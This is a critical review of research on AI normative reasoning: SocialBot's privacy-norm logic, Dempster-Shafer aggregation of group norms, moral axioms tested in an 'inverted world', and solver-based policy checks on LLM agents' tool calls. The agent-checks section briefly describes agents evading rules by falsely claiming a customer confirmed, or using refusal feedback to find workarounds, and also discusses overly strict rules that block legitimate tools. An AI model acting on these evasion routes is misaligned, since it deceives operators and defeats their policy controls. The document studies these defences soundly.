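The researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, so the test can't show whether the rules match what people mean. In several printed cases, Plato lets SocialBot share his preferences about drinks with Socrates and later says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks." SocialBot is then expected to refuse to tell Socrates. This result follows from Theorem 2 but is debatable, because someone who thought Socrates was still an exception would mark the refusal wrong.

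The statistical comparison adds little. Olson and colleagues calculate how likely a program would be to get every answer right by choosing at random from five responses, and the probability is practically zero. A program that always refused would be a more demanding comparison. Of the 20 cases that Olson prints, the expected answer is "I can't say" in ten and "I don't know" in six. A program that ignored all norms, never revealed anything and admitted when it had no information would therefore get 16 of the 20 right. (The 20 cases come from two short stretches of the dataset, so the proportion in the whole set may differ.)

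The trial included no real conversations. The researchers say they are collecting some, but that covering all the combinations this way will take a long time.

### When the knowledge base lacks a fact

SocialBot's answer in data point 766 depends on the fact that juice is a drink. Without that fact, the ban on discussing drinks wouldn't cover juice, Plato's permission would still apply, and SocialBot would tell Socrates about the juice. A rule against doing anything nobody has permitted wouldn't prevent this, because Plato has permitted it.

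The same mistake is more serious with medical information. Suppose Karli says, "You may share my medical records," and, "Do not share my diagnoses." Jan asks about her dementia. The right answer depends on two facts:

```
(genls SharingDementiaRecord SharingMedicalRecord)
(genls SharingDementiaRecord SharingDiagnosis)
```

If the second line is missing, the program reasons like this:

1. Sharing the dementia record is a way of sharing a medical record, so Karli's permission covers it.
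2. The program can't prove that sharing the dementia record shares a diagnosis, so it doesn't apply her ban.
3. With no ban that applies, it finds no exception to the permission.
4. It concludes that Karli permits the disclosure, and tells Jan.

| What the program knows about a dementia record | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| It is a medical record and a diagnosis | Withholds it |
| It is a diagnosis | Withholds it |
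| Neither | Withholds it |
| It is a medical record | Shares it |

A missing fact, like a missing detail in a plan, does harm only when it stops a ban from applying. This is because the program has to prove that a permission covers the act, but doesn't have to prove that no ban covers it.

Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish *subjective* optimization, based on what the agent believes, from *objective* optimization, based on the facts. In both, the best decision is the one that breaks the fewest norms, weighted by importance. Telling Jan about the dementia is subjectively compliant but objectively a violation. They prove that the two agree under certain conditions, one of which concerns the truthfulness of the agent's beliefs, but agreement isn't assured when the knowledge base has gaps.

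Commercial software can fail in the same way. Cedar, a language for access-control policies, denies any request that no policy permits. A single applicable `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`, so Cedar is stricter than SocialBot, where a later and narrower permission can defeat a ban. But Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. One Cloud Please gives an example in which a policy forbids connections to an administrator's endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. For calls from outside that network, the software omits the value instead of setting it to false. The `forbid` policy then causes an error, so Cedar ignores it, and a general permission lets the call through.

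Cedar reports the error, whereas the program in the dementia example gets only "false" from the entailment test. The program could require proof that a dementia record is *not* a diagnosis before sharing it, but then somebody would have to enter every such negative fact, and the program would refuse most requests until they did. An easier precaution would be to ask Karli whenever she has both a permission and a ban about her health and the program can't tell whether the ban applies.

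### Checks on language-model agents

Language-model agents act through tools, such as a function that cancels a booking. In several systems from 2025 and 2026, a separate program checks each tool call against formal rules before the tool runs. The check therefore happens even if whoever wrote the plan forgot to include it.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, write a company's policy as logical constraints. A solver blocks any tool call that contradicts the constraints and allows all others, which is the opposite of SocialBot's default. An early version of their airline rules allowed a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking but didn't state that later cancellations were forbidden, so the solver allowed those too. Under prohibitive closure, the permission alone would have ruled them out. The researchers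 had to find and tighten such rules by hand.

Rules can also be too strict. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn policies into rules that a simple program could enforce. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication. Their compiler looks for such defects by comparing each rule with the tools' specifications. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the candidate retail rules for structural faults. The researchers also tested the finished rules on recordings of successful conversations to find any that would have blocked legitimate work.

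Both groups tested their checks on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a policy of 1,242 words. The table covers only calls that change something, such as a booking, and gives the share that broke the rules.

| Study | Agent's model | Domain | Without checks | With checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winston and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Airline | About half | 29% |
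| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26B | Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26B | Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The two studies used different models and different measures of a violation, so their results aren't directly comparable. The 66.3% figure also depends on a strict reading of when the customer has to confirm a change, and falls to 36.8% under a looser reading.

A check that blocked everything would score perfectly on this measure, so it matters whether the agents could still do their jobs. With Yu and colleagues' checks, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 but completed at least as many tasks. Winston and colleagues' agent made slightly fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate stayed almost the same. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that checks can help agents complete tasks, because a forbidden call can damage the database so badly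 that the agent can no longer finish. Yu and colleagues report that the four hand-written checks in that study raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

These checks need facts too. Winston and colleagues had GPT-4o extract them from the conversation, so a misreading could let a forbidden call through. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from tool results and the user's statements, never from the agent's own claims. Otherwise, an agent could get past a rule about confirmation by asserting that the customer had confirmed.

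The systems also differ in what happens after a refusal. SocialBot declines, whereas Winston and colleagues' agent receives the constraints it violated and gets up to three more attempts. The agent can use that feedback to correct its plan, or possibly to find a way around the rule. Alcaraz studies such workarounds in learning agents as "norm avoidance".

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes rules that can refer to a record of earlier events, including those involving other agents, as well as to the current call. If SocialBot told Jan's assistant what Karli likes, such a rule could stop the assistant from telling Sam. SocialBot's own check doesn't cover what happens after it replies to Jan.

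Most of these systems take their norms from an organisation, which fixes them before the agent starts work. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) compiles company documents into a guard for each tool. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) is closer to SocialBot's subject, since it controls which documents a language model may retrieve for whom, but a policy authority sets the rules in advance as labels. In *Springdrift* (2026), the operator gives each norm one of 14 ranks, from ethical down to aesthetic, and nobody can change them while the agent is running. Its norms can be "required" or "ought", a distinction norm frames lack.

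Fixed rules are easier to inspect before anyone relies on them, but they don't suit Karli, who changes her instructions by talking to the agent. τ²-bench doesn't test whether an agent can keep up with such changes, because the airline's policy stays the same throughout.

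## Many speakers, and norms of the system's own

SocialBot consults one person's norms at a time. That suits private information, which has an owner, but a visitor who wonders whether to wear shoes in a foreign town needs to know what the people there think. Olson imagines an island whose inhabitants, the Flarps, include Karli and a barista named Demarcus. A microtheory for the group inherits from its members' microtheories:

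```
(genlMt FlarpsMt (SocialModelMtFn Karli))
(genlMt FlarpsMt (SocialModelMtFn Demarcus))
```

A query in `FlarpsMt` can now use every norm frame from either of them. But Olson and colleagues rely on the microtheory to identify whose norm a frame records, and `FlarpsMt` mixes the frames of several people.

The rules for conflicts between one speaker's statements then go wrong. Suppose Karli says on Monday, "You may go barefoot in public," and Demarcus says on Tuesday, "Do not go barefoot in public." If a program applies Inference Rule 1 in `FlarpsMt`, it reasons like this:

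1. Karli's permission covers going barefoot.
2. Demarcus's ban is newer and covers everything that the permission covers.
3. The ban overrides the permission, so the Flarps believe that going barefoot is impermissible.

The program has treated a disagreement between two people as one person's change of mind. If Demarcus had spoken on Sunday, it would have reached the opposite conclusion. Even if ninety-nine Flarps permitted going barefoot, a ban from the last one to speak would prevail. A narrower ban, such as "Do not run barefoot in public", would be an exception to everybody else's general permission, no matter who stated it or when.

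A programmer could make the rules compare only frames from the same speaker. The program would then correctly infer that Karli permits going barefoot and Demarcus forbids it, but it would still need a way to combine their views. Olson's method treats each statement as evidence about what the group believes and combines the evidence without regard to order.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The method uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which starts with a complete list of mutually exclusive answers to a question, here obligatory, optional and impermissible. Each piece of evidence distributes a total *mass* of 1 over sets of answers. Mass on a set of two answers supports that pair without favouring either, and mass on the full set is uncommitted.

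In Olson's story, Karli says "You don't have to wear shoes in public" in the library, where people speak freely, so the statement puts 0.9 on the set {optional, impermissible} and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Demarcus yells at a customer to put on shoes, but his boss has just scolded him, so his words put only 0.3 on {obligatory} and leave 0.7 uncommitted.

Two numbers describe how well the evidence supports a set of answers A:

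- **Belief**, Bel(A), is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A.
- **Plausibility**, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that overlap A. It equals 1 minus the belief in the answers outside A.

To combine two pieces of evidence, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass in one by each mass in the other and assigns the product to the answers the two sets share:

| | Karli: optional or impermissible (0.9) | Karli: uncommitted (0.1) |
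| --- | --- | --- |
| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Contradiction: 0.27 | Obligatory: 0.03 |
| Demarcus: uncommitted (0.7) | Optional or impermissible: 0.63 | Uncommitted: 0.07 |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.27 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.73, so that they add up to 1 again. In symbols, where K is the discarded mass:

m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / (1 − K), summed over all A and B with A ∩ B = C

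The belief that shoes are omissible (either optional or impermissible) is now 0.63 / 0.73, or 0.863. Its plausibility is 0.959. The program accepts an evaluation if the midpoint of these two numbers is at least 0.9. Here the midpoint is 0.911, so the program concludes that the Flarps don't think anyone has to wear shoes.

Olson prefers this theory to ordinary probability because it needs no prior estimate of what people on the island believe. It also handles weak evidence better. Slight evidence that Demarcus thinks shoes are obligatory shouldn't count as strong evidence that he thinks they aren't, but ordinary probability has to assign the remainder to the other answers.

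The figures for reliability are harder to justify. Olson proposes that hearers estimate how often they would say what they really thought in the speaker's situation, and assume that the speaker is like them. A program has no experience of situations such as working for a boss, so it has nothing to base this estimate on. Olson admits this, and in the experiments every statement is simply given a reliability of 0.9.

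### Eating on the bus

The 2021 paper by Olson and Forbus has an example with more disagreement. An agent encounters five statements about eating on the bus:

| Source | Statement | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bus driver | You may eat on the bus. | Optional |
| Close friend | You should not eat on the bus. | Impermissible |
| Another friend | Do not eat on the bus. | Impermissible |
| Stranger | You should eat on the bus. | Obligatory |
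| Sign | You can eat on the bus. | Optional |

Each statement puts 0.9 on its evaluation and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order, so we can multiply all five together and discard the contradictions at the end. For "optional" to survive, the three statements that favour something else must each contribute their uncommitted 0.1, and at least one of the two "optional" statements must contribute its 0.9. The surviving masses are:

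- Optional: 0.1³ × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.00099
- Impermissible: 0.1³ × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.00099
- Obligatory: 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009
- Uncommitted: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

These add up to only 0.00208. The other 0.99792, or about 99.8% of the combined mass, is contradiction, and the rule throws it away. Dividing by 0.00208 gives the final figures:

| Evaluation | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optional | 0.476 | 0.481 |
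| Impermissible | 0.476 | 0.481 |
| Obligatory | 0.043 | 0.048 |

(Olson and Forbus print 0.04 and 0.043 for "obligatory", so their upper figure is slightly too low.)

The intervals are very narrow, which in this theory means that the program has plenty of evidence. They don't show that only 0.208% of the combined mass survived, or that the five sources contradicted one another almost completely.

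Discarding contradictions makes sense when several sensors measure the same temperature, because if two disagree, at least one is wrong. Olson applies this to people by assuming that a belief of an agent is a belief of the agent's group. On that assumption, if Karli and Demarcus contradict each other, one of them must be unreliable. But the driver and the two friends could all be reporting their own views accurately. The disagreement that the rule discards is probably the most useful thing for a newcomer to know before eating.

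Olson considers counting how many people hold each view, but rejects it because people don't always say what they think. That is a good reason to give some statements less weight, but it doesn't justify assuming that the group has a single view.

None of the three evaluations of eating on the bus reaches the threshold of 0.9, but the weaker evaluation "omissible" does, with a midpoint of 0.954, because four of the five statements fit it. So the program can still conclude that nobody has to eat on the bus.

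### A majority of one

A threshold of 0.9 sounds as though it demands near-unanimity. To test this, suppose that n statements favour one evaluation, m statements favour another, and each has the usual masses of 0.9 and 0.1. The midpoint for the first evaluation is:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ) / (1 + 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵐ − 0.1ⁿ)

| Statements for and against | Share in favour | Midpoint | Accepted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
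| 1 to 0 | 100% | 0.950 | Yes |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.913 | Yes |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.991 | Yes |
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 0.500 | No |
| 51 to 50 | 50.5% | 0.909 | Yes |

In a large group, 0.1ⁿ is practically zero, so the midpoint depends only on the lead, n − m. A lead of one gives 1 / 1.1, or 0.909, whether the group has a hundred members or a million. One more Flarp can therefore move the program from no opinion to a settled belief about the whole island. (With three evaluations in play, a lead of one over each of the other two isn't enough. Two statements against one and one give 0.843.)

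Olson calls the threshold arbitrary and suggests that it could be lower for a gullible reasoner and higher for a skeptical one. But raising it to 0.95 would only mean that one side of a divided group needs a lead of two statements instead of one. No such threshold is equivalent to requiring a fixed share of the population. By contrast, Sarathy and colleagues update their robots' Dempster-Shafer intervals with a weighted average, which can keep an interval near the middle when the evidence is almost evenly split.

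The dissertation modifies Dempster's rule in two ways, and neither changes these results:

- If a piece of evidence leaves no mass uncommitted, the new rule sets a little aside. This prevents a completely trusted speaker from silencing everyone who disagrees. Statements that already leave 0.1 uncommitted stay as they are.
- If the program combines evidence with a total that already includes it, the total doesn't change. Thinking about Karli's remark twice doesn't make it count twice.

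For separate statements with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, the modified rule is the same as Dempster's rule, so a majority of one still decides the outcome.

The second change also leaves some totals impossible to combine. If one total contains statements from Karli and Demarcus, and another contains the same statement from Demarcus and one from Jan, the modified rule gives no result. It does give a result if Jan's statement is added to the first total by itself. Olson argues that how a program groups the evidence shouldn't matter, but here it determines whether there is a result. According to a footnote, a program could recover the separate statements by keeping better records.

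Repetition is also still a problem. If Demarcus tells customers to wear shoes on three different days, his three statements outnumber those of two people who each disagree once. Olson suggests counting only each person's latest statement. This would stop people from gaining extra votes by repeating themselves, though a majority of one person would still be enough.

The theory does guarantee consistency. If two evaluations exclude each other, the belief in one can't exceed 1 minus the plausibility of the other, so the midpoints of their belief-plausibility intervals add up to at most 1. With any threshold above 0.5, the program can't accept both, though it can still be wrong about a divided group.

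One use Olson proposes is guessing a new user's privacy norms from those of a group the user belongs to. If 51 colleagues allow SocialBot to share what they like and 50 forbid it, SocialBot would assume that a newcomer allows it. Olson acknowledges that attributing a group's belief to members who haven't spoken could lead to prejudice.

### Why a system might need its own norms

Even a perfect survey of the Flarps would show only what they believe. If they believed murder was fine, a program that adopted their norms would also treat murder as permitted. Olson's cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft took it down within a day.

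Olson supports the point with an argument about luck, using the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's character Gullible Joe. Joe's friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and he believes them. Even if the moon were made of cheese, Joe wouldn't *know* it, because he would have believed his friends either way. A program that learns norms only from testimony is in the same position, because if its trainers had been tired, joking or malicious, the same method would have taught it the opposite norms.

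Joe could check his belief by examining the moon, but no observation can confirm that people *ought* to do something. Olson therefore argues that a norm needs support from a more basic norm, and that the chain has to end in moral axioms. Olson acknowledges that this argument assumes objective moral truths exist. A reader who doubts this can still accept that a program which believes whatever it hears is easy to corrupt.

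### Seven axioms

The program stores its seven axioms as norm frames in the microtheory that describes the program. Six prohibit harming an agent, lying, breaking an agreement, acting unfairly, encroaching on someone's freedom, and preventing access to necessary resources. The seventh is an obligation to help. The frame for harm has the same slots as Karli's frames, but its first line has `MoralNorm` instead of `Norm` to mark it as an axiom. Its context is empty, its behaviour is any act of the type `HarmingAnAgent`, whoever does it, and its evaluation is `Impermissible`.

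The program derives more specific norms with the entailment test. If driving drunk entails harming someone, and harming someone is impermissible, then driving drunk is impermissible. Olson calls the result normative knowledge. The conclusion depends on facts about the world, so it wouldn't follow in a video game where crashes hurt nobody. But the test needs a strict entailment, and most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. Olson's own explanation is that driving drunk has a high *probability* of causing death and destruction. To ban it with the harm axiom, a programmer has to write a rule that treats this risk as a certainty.

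Derived norms take priority over learned ones. The program's own view, which Olson calls a normative attitude, comes from two rules:

```
(<== (normativeAttitude ?self ?b ?c ?eval)
     (normativeKnowledge ?self ?b ?c ?eval))

(<== (normativeAttitude ?self ?b ?c ?eval)
     (uninferredSentence
       (normativeKnowledge ?self ?b ?c ?eval))
     (normativeBelief ?group ?b ?c ?eval))
```

In English, the program adopts any evaluation that it can derive from its axioms. Otherwise it adopts what a group believes.

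As printed, the second rule can make the program adopt beliefs that conflict with its own norms. Suppose the program has derived that hitting people is impermissible, and the local population believes that it is obligatory. If someone asks whether the program considers hitting obligatory, `?eval` is `Obligatory`. The program can't derive that particular evaluation, so it accepts the population's belief and holds that hitting is both impermissible and obligatory. The 2023 paper by Olson and Forbus gives the correct condition, which is that the program adopts a belief only if it has no evaluation of the behaviour at all. A separate variable inside `uninferredSentence` would fix the rule.

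The second rule also accepts any group's belief. If the Flarps require shoes and their neighbours forbid them, the rule doesn't determine which group the program should follow.

### The inverted world

Olson and Forbus tested the axioms with a task from moral psychology. Researchers describe an act, such as a child hitting a brother or a boy entering the girls' bathroom, and ask participants whether it is acceptable. They then ask whether it would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. Participants tend to change their answer about the bathroom but not about the hitting, which suggests they distinguish moral rules from conventions.

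The test used 133 descriptions from earlier studies, covering 109 different cases, 34 moral and 75 conventional. The researchers turned the norm behind each into a frame, then reversed every evaluation to create an "inverted world", where people say that you should hit others, talk back to your teacher and eat with your fingers. A good program should learn the new table manners but still refuse to approve of hitting.

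| Inverted world | With axioms | Without axioms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral cases right | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Cases that rest on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Cases that rest on an obligation | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions learned | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The program rejected only one convention, the one about talking back to a teacher, because the knowledge base linked talking back with harm. In two moral cases, it gave the right verdict for an unexpected reason. In one of them, it classified coercing someone with a gun as harm instead of a restriction of freedom, which is also a reasonable classification.

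The zeros in the last column were inevitable, since that version of the program had received only reversed norms and had no other information to use. The useful result is that the axioms blocked every reversed prohibition while affecting almost none of the conventions. This is a weak test of how well the program combines evidence, because at least 85 of the 109 cases had only one statement each and therefore no disagreement to resolve.

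The 2023 paper lists five axioms, omitting the dissertation's two against lying and breaking agreements, and reports identical scores. The dissertation doesn't explain what those two axioms added.

### Why the obligation to help did so little

All six failures involved obligations. For instance, the program couldn't reject "You should not help someone that is injured", despite its axiom that one must help.

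This happens because, as in the 2024 calculus, prohibitions pass down to more specific acts and obligations pass up to more general ones. Helping someone entails performing a social action, so the axiom implies that one must perform some social action, which is true but useless. It doesn't imply that one must help this injured person, because the program could fulfil its obligation by helping somebody else.

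Axioms are about very general behaviours, so a prohibition covers the many more specific behaviours below them, while an obligation covers only the very few more general ones above. Olson compares this to Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which specify exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties such as helping others, which leave room for judgment about when and how much.

One remedy Olson suggests is to make the obligations more specific, as in "help someone who is unconscious". But a program would need many of these, and Olson's defence of the axioms depends on their being few and abstract. Another remedy is to reason about what happens if nobody helps. If leaving an unconscious person in the street causes harm, the ban on harm could forbid it.

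SocialBot's rules suggest a simpler remedy. They treat anything obligatory as also permitted, and they extend permission for a general action to more specific versions of it. An obligation to help would then make it permissible to help an injured person, which is enough to reject a ban on helping one. It would also make it permissible to help a burglar, so the prohibitions would have to take precedence.

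The same weakness affects bans that have nothing to do with helping. Olson ran the test with the original evaluations before reversing them. They included "If you are a male, you should not work as a nurse" and "If you are a female, you should not work as a mechanical engineer." The program gave the expected answer in all 109 cases, with or without axioms, so it adopted both bans. The axiom against unfairness didn't help, because a man who works as a nurse isn't treating anyone unfairly. The ban itself is unfair, but the axioms apply only to the act. They can stop a society from teaching the program that something harmful is fine, but can do almost nothing to block bans on harmless acts.

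### Who chooses the axioms?

People write the axioms, so the axioms are also a kind of testimony. One objection is that they merely give the programmers' opinions a higher status than everyone else's. Olson replies that a small set of very abstract axioms depends less on any one society, and that the people who write them should imagine not knowing their own place in society, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed. Olson is unsure whether this fully answers the objection.

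An axiom against harm mostly moves the disagreement into the background facts rather than removing it. Olson and Forbus mention a Brahmin belief that eating chicken after a funeral is wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. They want their program to reject this as a moral rule. But someone who holds the belief can fully accept the axiom. The dispute is about whether there is a soul to harm, and the program's answer depends on what its programmers entered about souls.

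People could also attack the program by giving it false facts. In the inverted world, people lied about norms, but the background knowledge stayed correct. If they had also taught the program that hitting doesn't hurt, the harm axiom would no longer have applied. Olson answers that a machine with senses could check such claims itself, which is plausible for hitting but less so for unfairness.

### The surgeon who has to cut

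A surgeon harms a patient by cutting them to cure them. Olson notes that an obligation to cure therefore often entails an obligation to harm, which contradicts the axiom. The reply is that such contradictions are useful because they reveal moral dilemmas. A person could then decide what to do, a program could compare degrees of harm, or someone could remove the dilemma by improving the world, as the invention of anaesthesia did for surgical pain.

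With the seven axioms, however, the program wouldn't find a contradiction, because it has no obligation to cure and its obligation to help doesn't pass down to surgery. It would derive that cutting the patient is impermissible, this would take priority over anything the hospital had taught it, and nobody would learn that there was a dilemma to resolve.

Olson also suggests treating the program's conclusions as reasons for or against an act and leaving the final judgment to a person. This is a better answer, although it gives up the idea of a program that acts on its own moral conclusions. Allowing exceptions would also help. Karli can forbid something in general and permit it in a particular case, but the rules that derive norms from the axioms can't, so a patient's consent doesn't change the norms they produce.

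### Facts added for the test

To connect the test cases to the axioms, Olson used 17 microtheories from NextKB and added 120 facts and 20 rules. One rule is that banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted the axioms.

Olson and Forbus accept that their approach faces a gap in knowledge, but argue that any moral program has to fill it. They say a model that learns from labelled examples alone may avoid the problem, but only by imitating other people's judgments. Olson adds that a child who learns why hitting is wrong understands more than one who learns only that it is wrong.

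This is a good argument for keeping facts separate from evaluations, but it doesn't make the score of 27 out of 27 more informative. The people who added the facts knew which acts the program would have to judge, so the result shows that the axioms work when the right facts are present. To find out how often the knowledge base would contain the right facts, someone else would have to write new cases after it was finished.
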